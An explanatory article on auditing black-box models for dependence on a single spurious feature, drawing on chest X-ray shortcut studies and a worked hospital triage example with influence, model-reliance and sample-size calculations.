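# Auditing Black-Box Models for Reliance on a Single Spurious Feature

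## What a single-feature audit asks

A single-feature audit tests whether a prediction model's answers depend on one property of the input that ought not to matter, such as the scanner that took an X-ray, a stamp in the corner of a form or one word in a letter. A feature is any property of the input that someone could check, such as "the patient is over 70" or "the image carries a letter R". Often the model is a black box, which means the auditor can send it inputs and read its outputs but can't see its code, its internal weights or the data used to build it. A hospital that rents a diagnostic service over the internet is usually in this position. A query is one input together with the answer the model returns, such as an X-ray and the answer "pneumonia".

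### Models that followed the hospital

The best-known cases come from chest X-rays. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 of them from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on NIH and Mount Sinai images and held out the Indiana images to test it on an unfamiliar source. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from NIH and Mount Sinai and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

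A drop like that could have many causes, but the team added a revealing check after outside reviewers had read the analysis. Radiologists' reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the team ranked every image solely by its hospital's average pneumonia rate. This rule scored 0.861 on the pooled images without using any pixels from the X-rays. When the network was tested within one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Much of its 0.931 therefore probably came from telling the two hospitals apart.

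A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark left and right, but most patches of the image indicated the hospital even without it.

Zech and colleagues also varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores have wide margins of error. Still, the gain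 on the training hospitals is hard to attribute to better reading of lungs.

The COVID-19 pandemic soon provided a purer example. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of model that several groups had published for detecting the disease in chest X-rays. Like those groups, they took all their positive images from a public repository, which had gathered 408 of them from journal figures and websites, and all their negative images from the NIH's large collection. Janizek, in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), calls this worst-case confounding, in which a model can get every answer right just by recognising the source. On X-rays from Spain's Valencia region, the models lost half their predictive performance.

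An outside auditor could repeat the next test DeGrave and colleagues ran. They took one positive and one negative X-ray and swapped the small markers that distinguish left from right. The model's odds for COVID-19 rose about a millionfold in the negative image (13.85 in log odds) and fell by a factor of about 280 in the positive one. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their reported p-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as far, and only four raised the negative image's score further. The figures describe a single pair of images, but they isolate the marker's effect, which the drop in Valencia does not.

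It is unclear how much harm such models did. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one such model, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but outsiders could not tell whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

### The same trouble in 2026

Newer equipment still has this problem. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, a young technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound they produce. They examined four machines of the same make and model, and used images from two of them for the tests on patients. After they corrected the images for broken sensors and known noise patterns, a network could still identify which machine had taken an image, with an AUC of 1.0. The AUC for detecting peripheral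 artery disease, the disease of interest, was much lower, at about 0.77.

The team next chose training images so that the correlation between machine and illness ranged from zero to perfect. With no correlation, the disease classifier performed about equally well on patients from both machines. At a correlation of 0.25, the bias was already visible. At a perfect correlation, the classifier classified everyone on one machine as ill and everyone on the other as healthy. The researchers set these correlations themselves, tested no commercial product, and used two machines that were different versions of the same model. The study therefore shows how readily the failure arises, but not how often it happens in clinics.

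Even the unbiased classifier carried information about the scanner in its early layers, though its answers did not noticeably depend on that information. Auditors therefore cannot conclude that a model uses the scanner's identity just because they can recover it from the model. The audit is meant to determine whether the model's answers depend on it.

### Why a good score proves so little

A spurious feature is an input property that correlates with the right answer in the available data but is not a valid basis for it, as the style of the side marker correlated with COVID-19. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such a feature, such as predicting COVID-19 from the marker's style. It works only while the correlation holds.

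*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many separate failures of neural networks to shortcuts and explains the mechanism with a toy task. A small network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller) or go by position. All three work well on new pictures that keep the shapes in the same corners. The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in the wrong corners.

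Developers normally test a model on held-out data, a random portion of their collection that they don't use for training. This helps detect a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split preserves the link between marker and disease in both portions. If two rules give different answers on 5% of inputs, their accuracies on inputs from the same distribution cannot differ by more than five percentage points, however many examples the developer holds out. In the COVID-19 data, a rule based on the source and a rule based on the lungs could both have been right every time, in which case no score on that data could have distinguished them.

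A conflict case can separate a model that relies on the spurious feature from one that relies on the proper evidence, because the two point to different answers. A star in a moon's corner is one example. A well-studied medical example involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by putting a drain into the chest, so many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a drain. A patient with a collapsed lung but no drain yet is a conflict case, and is also the patient who most needs the diagnosis. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that scored an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compares newer models that learn from images and text together, and reports a gap in the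 same direction, on a related measure, for all but one of them.

Such a gap could appear even in a model without a shortcut, because an untreated lung may be harder to judge. The labels can also be wrong. When Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images of patients without pneumothorax, they found a drain in three that the dataset listed as having none. The gap in their own test was small, 0.840 against 0.812. Comparing groups of patients therefore raises a suspicion of a shortcut, but confirming it requires a test like the marker swap, which changes only one thing.

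Data from a new hospital does not necessarily include conflict cases, in which the spurious feature and the label disagree. DeGrave and colleagues point out that some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. Their networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at unfamiliar hospitals as well as familiar ones, so a model that relied on either could perform just as well at a new hospital. Chest drains accompany collapsed lungs nearly everywhere, so a model that detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung can pass every test on outside data.

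### A triage model with 1,024 fields

Suppose a hospital uses a triage model, a program that sorts arriving patients into "urgent" and "not urgent". For each patient, the model receives 1,024 yes/no fields, such as fever, low blood oxygen and a shadow on the left lung. One field records whether staff took the X-ray with a portable scanner. The supplier keeps the model's workings secret, so the auditor can only fill in the fields and read the answer. The auditor cannot try every combination, because there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> of them, a number with 309 digits.

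The portable field would predict urgency rather well. Zech and colleagues note that staff at Mount Sinai bring a portable scanner to patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department. They raise the possibility, which they did not test, that a pneumonia model could learn this cue. Suppose that in the invented hospital's records the portable field and the right answer agree for 95 patients in 100. A model that reads this field and ignores the other 1,023 will then be about 95% accurate on held-out records, which looks respectable. It will be wrong on all of the other five patients. These are the conflict cases, such as a stable patient whom staff scanned in bed because the lift was out of order, or a man with failing lungs who walked in and stood at the fixed machine.

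How much those five matter depends on the operating distribution, which is the mix of inputs the deployed system receives. Here, those inputs are the patients who come in, with their usual rates of fever and portable scans. Filling in each of the 1,024 fields by coin toss would produce a very different mix, with a quarter of the patients marked as both newborn and retired.

A function is any fixed rule that turns an input into an answer. The distance between two functions is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which they give different answers. In symbols, the distance between *f* and *g* under a distribution *D* is the probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) when *x* is drawn from *D*. The rule "portable means urgent" is at distance 0.05 from the correct triage rule in the hospital's records. If the hospital later buys more portable scanners and uses them on every second patient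 regardless of condition, the distance between the two rules becomes 0.5.

A function is ε-far from a given kind of function if it differs from every function of that kind on at least a share ε of inputs, where ε (the Greek letter epsilon) is a small number the auditor picks. The kind "answers fixed by a single field" contains 2,048 rules, because each of the 1,024 fields can count for urgency or against it. A triage model that contradicts each of these rules on at least one patient in ten is 0.1-far from them all. A model that follows the portable field for all but 3 patients in 100 is not 0.1-far, because it differs from one of the rules on only 3% of patients. Auditors need the margin because no practical number of queries can distinguish a model that always follows one field from a model that departs from it once in a billion patients.

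A flawless triage model also lies within 0.05 of the portable rule, because portable scans and urgent patients go together in this hospital. Closeness to a single-feature rule on ordinary patients therefore doesn't show that a model relies on that feature. The auditor has to look at conflict cases, or change the portable field alone and measure how often the answer changes, a quantity theorists call the field's influence.

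### Who decides what is spurious

Calling a feature "spurious" is a judgement about what ought to count as evidence, not a fact about the data. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this about their toy task, saying the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". People expect a star to be identified by its shape, but nothing in the training pictures rules out identifying it by its position.

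Medical cases are seldom as clear as a metal token. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”* describes work at the University of Warwick on models that predict a tumour's genetic make-up from microscope images. A model meant to detect mutations in the gene BRAF may instead detect microsatellite instability, another tumour property that often occurs with them. The association is biologically real, but it is a poor basis for predicting BRAF mutations because some tumours have one without the other. The Warwick team found that accuracy fell substantially when they tested models within narrower groups, such as tumours that all had the instability.

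A feature can be spurious even if it keeps working elsewhere. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that exploits common medical practice may generalise well and still be of little clinical use. For example, one doctor will say that the portable field belongs in the triage decision because it records that a colleague at the bedside thought the patient too ill to move. Another will object that the hospital bought the model for an independent opinion, and that a model which uses the field repeats the staff's own opinion. The auditor's queries establish how the model's answer depends on the field, but the two doctors could accept all the results and still disagree about whether it should.

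## Choosing the claim, the access and the threshold

"The model relies on the scanner" can mean that reversing the portable field changes some of the model's answers, that the field determines the answer regardless of the other 1,023 fields, or that the model's accuracy depends on the field and drops once the field carries no information. An auditor who measures one of these and reports another will mislead the hospital, even if the queries were careful. The choice of claim also determines which inputs the auditor must be able to send, and how many.

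### Influence, agreement and accuracy lost

The auditor draws a patient's record *x* at random from a stated distribution, and the model gives the answer *f*(*x*). The answer based on the portable field alone is *s*(*x*), which is "urgent" for a portable scan and "not urgent" otherwise. The right answer is *y*, and Pr stands for probability.

For the field's influence, let *x*′ be the same record with only the portable field reversed. Then

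influence = Pr[*f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*′)].

*Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) credits Ben-Or and Linial with introducing the idea in 1985. Much of its vocabulary comes from elections. O'Donnell's (2021) textbook on functions with yes/no inputs treats each input as a voter and the output as the winner. A voter is pivotal if changing their vote changes the result, and a function that always copies one voter is called a dictator.

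The claim that the field alone fixes the answer concerns the model's distance from a single-feature model. For a named field there are only two such models, the rule "portable means urgent" and its opposite, so

distance = the smaller of Pr[*f*(*x*) ≠ *s*(*x*)] and Pr[*f*(*x*) = *s*(*x*)].

The second of those probabilities is the model's agreement with the field, which is often easier to interpret. A model that calls every patient urgent uses no field, so it also depends on "at most one field", and O'Donnell's count of such functions includes the two constant ones. An audit for a dominant field should exclude them.

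The claim about accuracy requires the right answers as well. Let *z* be the record *x* after the auditor has replaced its portable value with that of another patient picked at random. This scrambling keeps the overall share of portable scans but breaks their link with illness. Then

accuracy lost = Pr[*f*(*x*) = *y*] − Pr[*f*(*z*) = *y*].

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a ratio instead. Their "model reliance" is the model's expected error after scrambling the feature divided by its expected error before. A value of 1 means scrambling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means it doubles the error. They trace the measure to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests.

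### High influence without agreement

Influence and agreement are easy to confuse because they coincide in the simplest case. Three small models show how they differ. Suppose the auditor fills in every field by an independent, fair coin toss.

| The model answers "urgent" when | Influence of the portable field | Agreement with the field |
|---|---|---|
| the scan was portable | 1 | 100% |
| exactly one of portable scan and fever is present (XOR) | 1 | 50% |
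| at least two of portable scan, low oxygen and lung shadow are present (majority) | 1/2 | 75% |

In the XOR model, reversing the portable field always reverses the answer. But the model answers "urgent" for a portable scan when the patient has no fever and "not urgent" when the patient has one, so the answer matches the field only half the time. An auditor who saw the answer change in every pair would be wrong to conclude that the model copies the field.

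In the majority model, the portable field affects the answer only when the two symptoms disagree, which happens on half of the records. On those records, the answer always matches the field. On the other half, the symptoms determine the answer, which matches the field by chance half the time. The answer therefore matches the field on 75% of all records (50% plus 25%).

The general relation comes from sorting all possible records into pairs that differ only in the portable field. If a pair gets the same answer twice, the model agrees with the field on exactly one of the two records. If the answer changes, the model agrees with the field on both records or on neither. With *I* for the influence and *q* for the share of changing pairs in which the answer moves in the field's direction,

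agreement = (1 − *I*)/2 + *I* × *q*.

The XOR model has *I* = 1 and *q* = 1/2, while the majority model has *I* = 1/2 and *q* = 1. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) gives the algebra behind these figures. If +1 means yes and −1 means no, the majority of three inputs equals ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ + ½*x*₃ − ½*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. The coefficient of a single input is how often the output agrees with that input minus how often it disagrees, which here is 75% − 25% = ½. In the XOR model that coefficient is zero.

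So on coin-toss inputs, a low influence rules out a model that copies the field, but a high influence doesn't establish that the model copies it. The auditor can often settle the question without extra queries by recording the direction of each change in the output, not just whether it changed.

These figures do not automatically apply to real patients. O'Donnell concedes that the assumption of independent, evenly split votes "might seem somewhat unrealistic" but defends it as a basis for comparing rules when nothing better is known. If each symptom occurs in only 10% of patients, still independently, the two symptoms differ on 18% of records, so the portable field's influence in the majority model falls from 50% to 18% even though the model is unchanged. An influence figure is therefore incomplete unless its distribution is also given. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional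 Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) accordingly defines influence for whatever distribution the auditor specifies.

### An example with the right answers attached

A made-up example with 1,000 patients, 500 of them urgent, shows how accuracy lost works. The portable field correctly indicates urgency for 950 patients, and the 50 exceptions are split evenly between urgent and non-urgent. Low oxygen and lung shadow are each correct for 80% of patients, and the three signs err independently.

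| Model | Influence | Agreement with the field | Accuracy | Accuracy after scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the portable field | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Majority of portable scan, low oxygen and lung shadow | 32% | 93% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| Always right, ignores the portable field | 0% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The copying model and the majority model are almost equally accurate, but scrambling the field lowers the copying model's accuracy by 45 points and the majority model's by 14.4. The flawless model never uses the field, yet its predictions match the field more often than the majority model's do.

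The error ratio is 10 for the copying model and about 3.6 for the majority model. It is undefined for the flawless model, whose original error is zero. A ratio of 10 could also describe a model whose error rises from 0.1% to 1%, which few hospitals would worry about, so it is better to report both error rates. The ratio can also fall below 1. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that treats a feature as a sign of the outcome when it is really a sign against it. If the hospital moved its portable scanners to the outpatient clinic, the copying model would do better with scrambled values than with true ones.

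Scrambling a field can also leave accuracy unchanged even when reversing that field would change every answer. Suppose that half of these patients had a fever, and that fever was unrelated to urgency or the choice of scanner. The XOR model would then be right half the time both before and after scrambling, although the field's influence would be 1. A loss of accuracy does imply influence, because scrambling can alter an answer only on records where reversing the field would alter it. The accuracy lost therefore cannot exceed the influence on the same patients.

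*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that scrambling a feature destroys its joint pattern with correlated features as well as the information in the feature itself. A scrambled record may combine "portable scan" with "walked to the X-ray room", and part of the lost accuracy may arise because the model handles such records poorly. Fisher and colleagues offer a variant that counts only the information a feature adds to the others. The two versions can give very different figures for a feature that nearly duplicates another.

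### What the auditor can send

Some suppliers let the auditor construct any input, which makes it possible to test all three claims. The auditor can reverse the portable field in a record and send both versions, compare the model's answers with the field's value, or scramble the field in records with known right answers. Changing the field without disturbing anything else is easy for a tick-box but hard for an X-ray. Without a sample of patient records to start from, the auditor can measure influence only on invented patients, who may not be realistic.

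A pool is a fixed collection of real inputs from which the auditor may choose. It works well for measuring agreement and for finding conflict cases, such as the stable patients with portable scans. Influence is much harder to measure directly, because the auditor needs two records that differ on the portable field and match on the other 1,023, and even a large hospital will have few such pairs. Pools also generally lack scrambled records. An auditor who compares patients that are merely similar must assume that the remaining differences don't matter. Working from a pool usually takes more queries as well.

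With past logs, the auditor cannot choose the inputs. The logs record the inputs the system received and the answers it returned, which is enough to measure agreement on the operating distribution, and accuracy if someone later established the right answers. The auditor can also calculate the gap between the share of portable patients called urgent and the share of other patients called urgent, but this does not measure how much the portable field influences the answers. Among the 1,000 invented patients, the flawless model calls 95% of portable patients urgent and 5% of the rest, a gap of 90 points, although it does not use that field. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies this kind of gap, known as demographic parity, as a measure of fairness between groups.

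Fisher and colleagues show what an auditor might learn without querying a model. They studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, using criminal records from Broward County, Florida. They fitted a broad class of their own models to predict the COMPAS score, then computed the least and the most that any well-performing model in the class could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. As they state, this conclusion assumes that at least one well-performing model in their class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody could check from the records alone.

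In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) define precisely what queries can settle about a model. They call a property testable on a set of inputs if any two models that give the same answers on the whole set must also have the same value of the property. In symbols, if *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*) for every *x* in the set, then *s*(*h*₁) = *s*(*h*₂), where *s* is the score that measures the property. Their main example is feature sensitivity, another name for influence, which is the share of input pairs differing only in one feature that get different answers from the model. They prove it is testable by showing that if two models answer every input alike, the same pairs get different answers from both, so the shares are equal.

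An auditor cannot test, in this sense, whether the supplier trained the model on portable scans, because two models with different training histories can give identical answers. Nor can the auditor test whether a network's early layers contain scanner information, which Bender and colleagues found even in an unbiased classifier.

Whether an auditor can test a property depends as much on the set of inputs as on the property itself. Suppose the pool comes from a week in which every urgent patient had a portable scan and nobody else did. The copying model has an influence of 1 and the flawless model has an influence of 0, but they give the same answers on the whole pool. The auditor can test influence on the set of all records but not on this pool, even by sending it a thousand times.

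Even with full access, an auditor relies on the supplier being honest. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor cannot tell if the supplier answers from a different model, and they suggest giving the model to a trusted third party.

### How many pairs to send

An auditor who only wants to know whether the influence reaches some threshold ε needs surprisingly few queries. If the influence is at least ε, a randomly drawn pair shows no change with probability at most 1 − ε. The probability that *m* independent pairs all show no change is then at most (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is never more than e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. To keep this risk of missing the influence below δ, it is enough that

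*m* ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives 300 pairs, and the exact expression (0.99)<sup>*m*</sup> ≤ 0.05 gives 299. Each pair takes two queries, so 299 pairs require 598 queries. Reducing the risk of a miss from 5% to 1% raises the number of pairs only to 459. With δ still at 5%, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of pairs about tenfold, to 2,995.

Estimating the influence takes more. Let α be the largest error the auditor will accept. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, limits the probability of a larger error to 2e<sup>−2α²*m*</sup>. Setting this equal to δ gives

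*m* = ln(2/δ)/(2α²).

By Hoeffding's inequality, 4,612 pairs are enough to keep the error within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Keeping it within one point takes 18,445, because halving the error quadruples the number. Yan and Zhang find the same inverse-square growth for their fairness gap. Hoeffding's numbers are conservative because the inequality holds for every sample size and every true influence. The formula that pollsters use, which approximates the errors by a bell curve, gives about 2,400 pairs for the two-point error in the worst case.

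The same rule applies to agreement, which takes one query per record instead of two. Measuring lost accuracy requires more records. Scrambling a record can turn a right answer into a wrong one, turn a wrong answer into a right one, or do neither, and this wider range of outcomes quadruples the number needed. Estimating the loss to within two percentage points then takes about 18,400 records with known right answers, and obtaining these is often the main obstacle.

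Neither formula depends on the number of fields, so auditing a model with a million fields takes no more pairs than auditing one with ten, provided the auditor has named the field to test in advance.

Some suppliers return an explanation with each answer, which can further reduce the number of queries needed. Yadav and colleagues studied such models. If the supplier returns the nearest input that would have received the opposite answer, and the model is a simple weighted sum with a cut-off, a single query shows whether the feature has any weight. They also tested decision trees whose supplier reveals the chain of checks behind each answer. On three public datasets, their method needed between 2 and 54 queries on average to find the feature in use, while random testing needed between 9 and 905. These reductions depend on truthful explanations and on knowing what kind of model it is.

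The threshold is a judgement about harm, and the auditor should fix it before seeing any results. In a hospital with 50,000 patients a year, an influence of 1% means that the choice of scanner alone would determine the model's answer for 500 of them. But a small influence is not always a sign of trouble. If a model takes a majority vote of 1,023 fields set by coin tosses, and all count equally, each has an influence of about 2.5% by O'Donnell's approximation. A 1% threshold would flag every field, though none dominates.

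### When no answer changes

If the auditor sends 299 pairs and the answer never changes, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the portable field's influence is below 1%, but only on the distribution that supplied the pairs. The 95% means that the test would miss an influence of 1% or more at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular model's influence is below 1%, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

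The result doesn't show that the field has no influence. Yadav and colleagues allow for this when they define a successful auditor, who must answer "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ when the sensitivity exceeds ε, and must always answer "no" when it is zero. The definition sets no requirement for sensitivities between zero and ε. One of their decision trees, which predicted credit default, checked the borrower's sex at 20 of its 1,030 nodes, and random testing took 905 queries on average to detect that the tree used sex. An auditor who stopped after 299 pairs would probably have missed it.

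An average over all patients can also miss reliance within a small group. Suppose the portable field determined the triage model's output for every patient with a rare condition that affects one in 1,000, and had no effect for everyone else. A random sample of 299 pairs would miss this reliance about 74% of the time. An auditor worried about such a group has to draw a separate 299 pairs from that group.

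If the model always returns the same answer to the same input, a single observed change proves that the field can affect the answer. It does not show that the influence reaches the threshold, because a model with an influence of 0.1% still has about a one in four chance of producing at least one change in 299 pairs.

If the influence is below 1% on the hospital's own patients, scrambling the portable field there would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the model could still use what the field stands for. Another field might record that the patient stayed in bed, and a model could take the same cue from it even if the portable field had no influence on its output. Yadav and colleagues mention a similar worry about home postcodes, which can stand in for race in a lending model that never receives race as an input.

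The result also applies only to the model that answered the queries. Yan and Zhang construct a case in which an auditor accurately estimates a model's fairness from half of the possible inputs. The company then switches to another model that gives the same answers on that half, and the fairness gap changes by as much as 50 percentage points.

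## Testing a named feature by changing it alone

When the hospital already suspects the portable field, the auditor can test it directly. The auditor draws real records at random from the operating distribution and makes a counterfactual edit of each, which is a copy with only the portable field reversed. The auditor runs the model on both versions and counts how often the two answers differ. The auditor then repeats the test with a control edit, which reverses a field that ought to be irrelevant, and reports both counts with an interval for sampling error.

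### Reversing the scanner field for 2,000 patients

Suppose the auditor draws 2,000 records from last year's arrivals and uses as the control a field that records whether the patient registered at the second desk. The auditor also reverses low oxygen, which any triage model should use. Each patient takes four queries, for a total of 8,000. If the supplier's software silently ignored edited fields, the portable field and low oxygen would both appear to have no effect, and the auditor would know from the low-oxygen result that something was wrong.

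| Field reversed | Answers changed, out of 2,000 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scan | 168 | 8.4% | 7.2% to 9.6% |
| Second desk (control) | 6 | 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.7% |
| Low oxygen | 412 | 20.6% | 18.8% to 22.4% |

The first and last intervals come from the bell-curve formula that pollsters use. It works poorly with only six changes, so the desk row uses an exact binomial calculation. If the hospital set its threshold at 1% beforehand, the portable field's rate is well over it. In a year with 50,000 similar patients, the model's answer would depend on that field for about 4,200.

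The desk count shows how easily the answers change after any small edit. The answer for a patient close to the model's cut-off may change whatever the auditor alters, and a model that answers identical records differently from one day to the next would show changes even without an edit. In this sample, 165 answers changed only with the portable edit, 3 only with the desk edit and 3 with both. The portable edit changed 8.1 percentage points more of the answers than the desk edit, with an interval of 6.9 to 9.3 points. It is safer to use several controls, because a single one can be an unlucky choice, for instance if the second desk is the one beside the ambulance entrance.

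The auditor should also record the direction of each change. Suppose that in 161 of the 168 pairs the model answered "urgent" for the portable version and "not urgent" for the other, and the other 7 pairs went the opposite way. Marking every patient as portable instead of none would then raise the share called urgent by 7.7 percentage points (161 minus 7, divided by 2,000). This net shift can be much smaller than the influence. In the XOR model, where fever reverses the effect of a portable scan, changing the field changes every answer, but the net shift is zero if half the patients have a fever.

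Some edited records, like scrambled ones, will describe patients who could not exist, and the model's answers to those records may not be typical.

Software can run these comparisons in bulk. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) extends NOMOS, a program in which the tester writes a rule about two or more of a model's answers. For example, a model that grants someone a loan must still grant it if the person's salary rises. NOMOS then generates thousands of test cases and lists the violations. The extension skips a query when earlier answers have already settled the outcome. This made testing a median 33% faster and found the same number of violations. The time saved depends on the rule. An auditor checking only whether a portable scan ever turns "not urgent" into "urgent" can stop after one query if the fixed-scanner version is already "urgent",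 but counting changes in both directions always takes two queries.

### Scrambling the field when the right answers are known

Paired edits measure how often the field changes an answer, but not whether the change makes the answer better or worse. Permutation importance measures this using records with known right answers. The auditor shuffles the portable column once, which randomly reassigns its 2,000 values among the patients, and records how much the model's error rises.

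The result of a single shuffle depends partly on luck. For their model reliance, Fisher and colleagues instead average over every possible pairing of two different patients. Patient *j* keeps their own right answer and all their other fields, but borrows the portable value of patient *i*. With *n* patients,

switched error = [1/(*n*(*n* − 1))] × the sum, over all *i* ≠ *j*, of the model's error on patient *j* with patient *i*'s portable value.

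Model reliance is the switched error divided by the original error. The average excludes cases where *i* equals *j*, because a patient's own value keeps its real link with illness and would bias the estimate.

For 2,000 patients there are 3,998,000 such pairs. When that is too many, Fisher and colleagues suggest splitting the records in half and swapping values between the halves, patient 1 with patient 1,001 and so on, which takes only 2,000 further queries. A yes/no field needs no further queries, because every borrowed value is either the patient's own value or its reverse, and the auditor has already collected the model's outputs for both.

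Suppose that senior doctors establish the right answers for the 2,000 patients, half of whom had portable scans. The model is wrong on 120 of the original records, or 6%. Reversing the portable field for everyone changes the model's answer for 168 patients, of whom 138 originally had a right answer and 30 a wrong one. The model therefore makes 120 + 138 − 30 = 228 errors on the reversed records, or 11.4%. The switched error is the error rate when each patient is given the portable value of another patient picked at random. That value is the opposite one almost exactly half the time, so the switched error lies midway between 6% and 11.4%, at 8.7%. The model reliance is the switched error divided by the original error, 8.7/6 = 1.45, and the accuracy lost is the difference between them, 2.7 points.

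As with the XOR model, the two measures can disagree. If the original answer had been right for only 84 of the 168 patients, the model reliance would have been 1. Influence is better for estimating how many patients would get a different answer because of the scanner, while model reliance is better for estimating how much of the supplier's advertised accuracy would disappear if the scanner stopped indicating who was ill. Any mistakes in the doctors' labels carry over into model reliance.

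Scrambling also suits features that have no opposite, such as age or scanner make. The borrowed values occur in the same proportions as in the hospital's records, whereas an auditor making paired edits has to choose which values to compare.

Fisher and colleagues contrast model reliance with another common procedure, which trains one model with the feature and one without it, then compares their errors. This procedure requires access to the training process, and because it compares two models, it doesn't measure how much either relies on the feature. A triage model retrained without the portable field might recover all its accuracy from a field that records whether the patient stayed in bed. The comparison would then show no loss, even if the hospital's current model only copied the portable field.

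### Edits that change more than intended

Letters, like X-rays, are harder to edit cleanly than tick-boxes. Suppose the triage model also reads the referral letter, and the auditor suspects that it reacts to the remark that staff took the X-ray at the bedside. The auditor could ask a language model to remove only that remark, but the rewrite may also correct the spelling, soften the tone or add a few words. If the triage model's answer then changes, any of these edits could be the reason.

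A control edit can account for some of this error, as the random patch swaps by DeGrave and colleagues did. Cutting and pasting can leave unnatural edges around the random patches as well as the side marker, so edges alone would not explain why swapping the marker had a larger effect.

Text edits also need checking. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used language models to edit job, loan and university applications, and another language model to judge whether each kind of edit had changed anything besides its target. This check removed 42% of the features they had planned to test. The judging model's ratings were within one point of human raters' 80% of the time, so some flawed edits probably got through.

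Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for the editing error instead of trying to eliminate it. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's responses and are used by developers to train it. They ask a language model to rewrite each text twice, first to reverse the feature and then to restore it. They then compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. For a letter that mentions the bedside X-ray, the auditor would compare a rewrite that removes the remark to a second rewrite that restores it.

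The reason this helps is easiest to see if the score is a sum of two parts. One part comes from the feature under test and from everything the rewriter leaves alone. The other, *E*, comes from whatever the rewriter disturbs, such as spelling. For a text that has the feature at the start,

original − first rewrite = effect of the feature + *E*(original) − *E*(first rewrite)

second rewrite − first rewrite = effect of the feature + *E*(second rewrite) − *E*(first rewrite).

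If the rewriter always corrects spelling, both rewrites have clean spelling and the two *E* terms in the second line cancel. These terms need to be equal only on average over many texts, not for each one. For a text that originally lacks the feature, the auditor adds it and then removes it, and subtracts in the opposite order.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with one. One review, with mistakes in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, which it hadn't been asked to do, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would imply that starting with a vowel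 lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero as the researchers added more mistakes, as did a plain comparison of average scores. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

In another test, they estimated how review length affected a classifier that judges whether a review is positive. Using about 9,000 reviews, they raised the proportion of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%, and raised the proportion of negative reviews that were short to match. The plain comparison's estimate closely tracked this artificial correlation. Both rewriting methods estimated effects near zero, but only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew.

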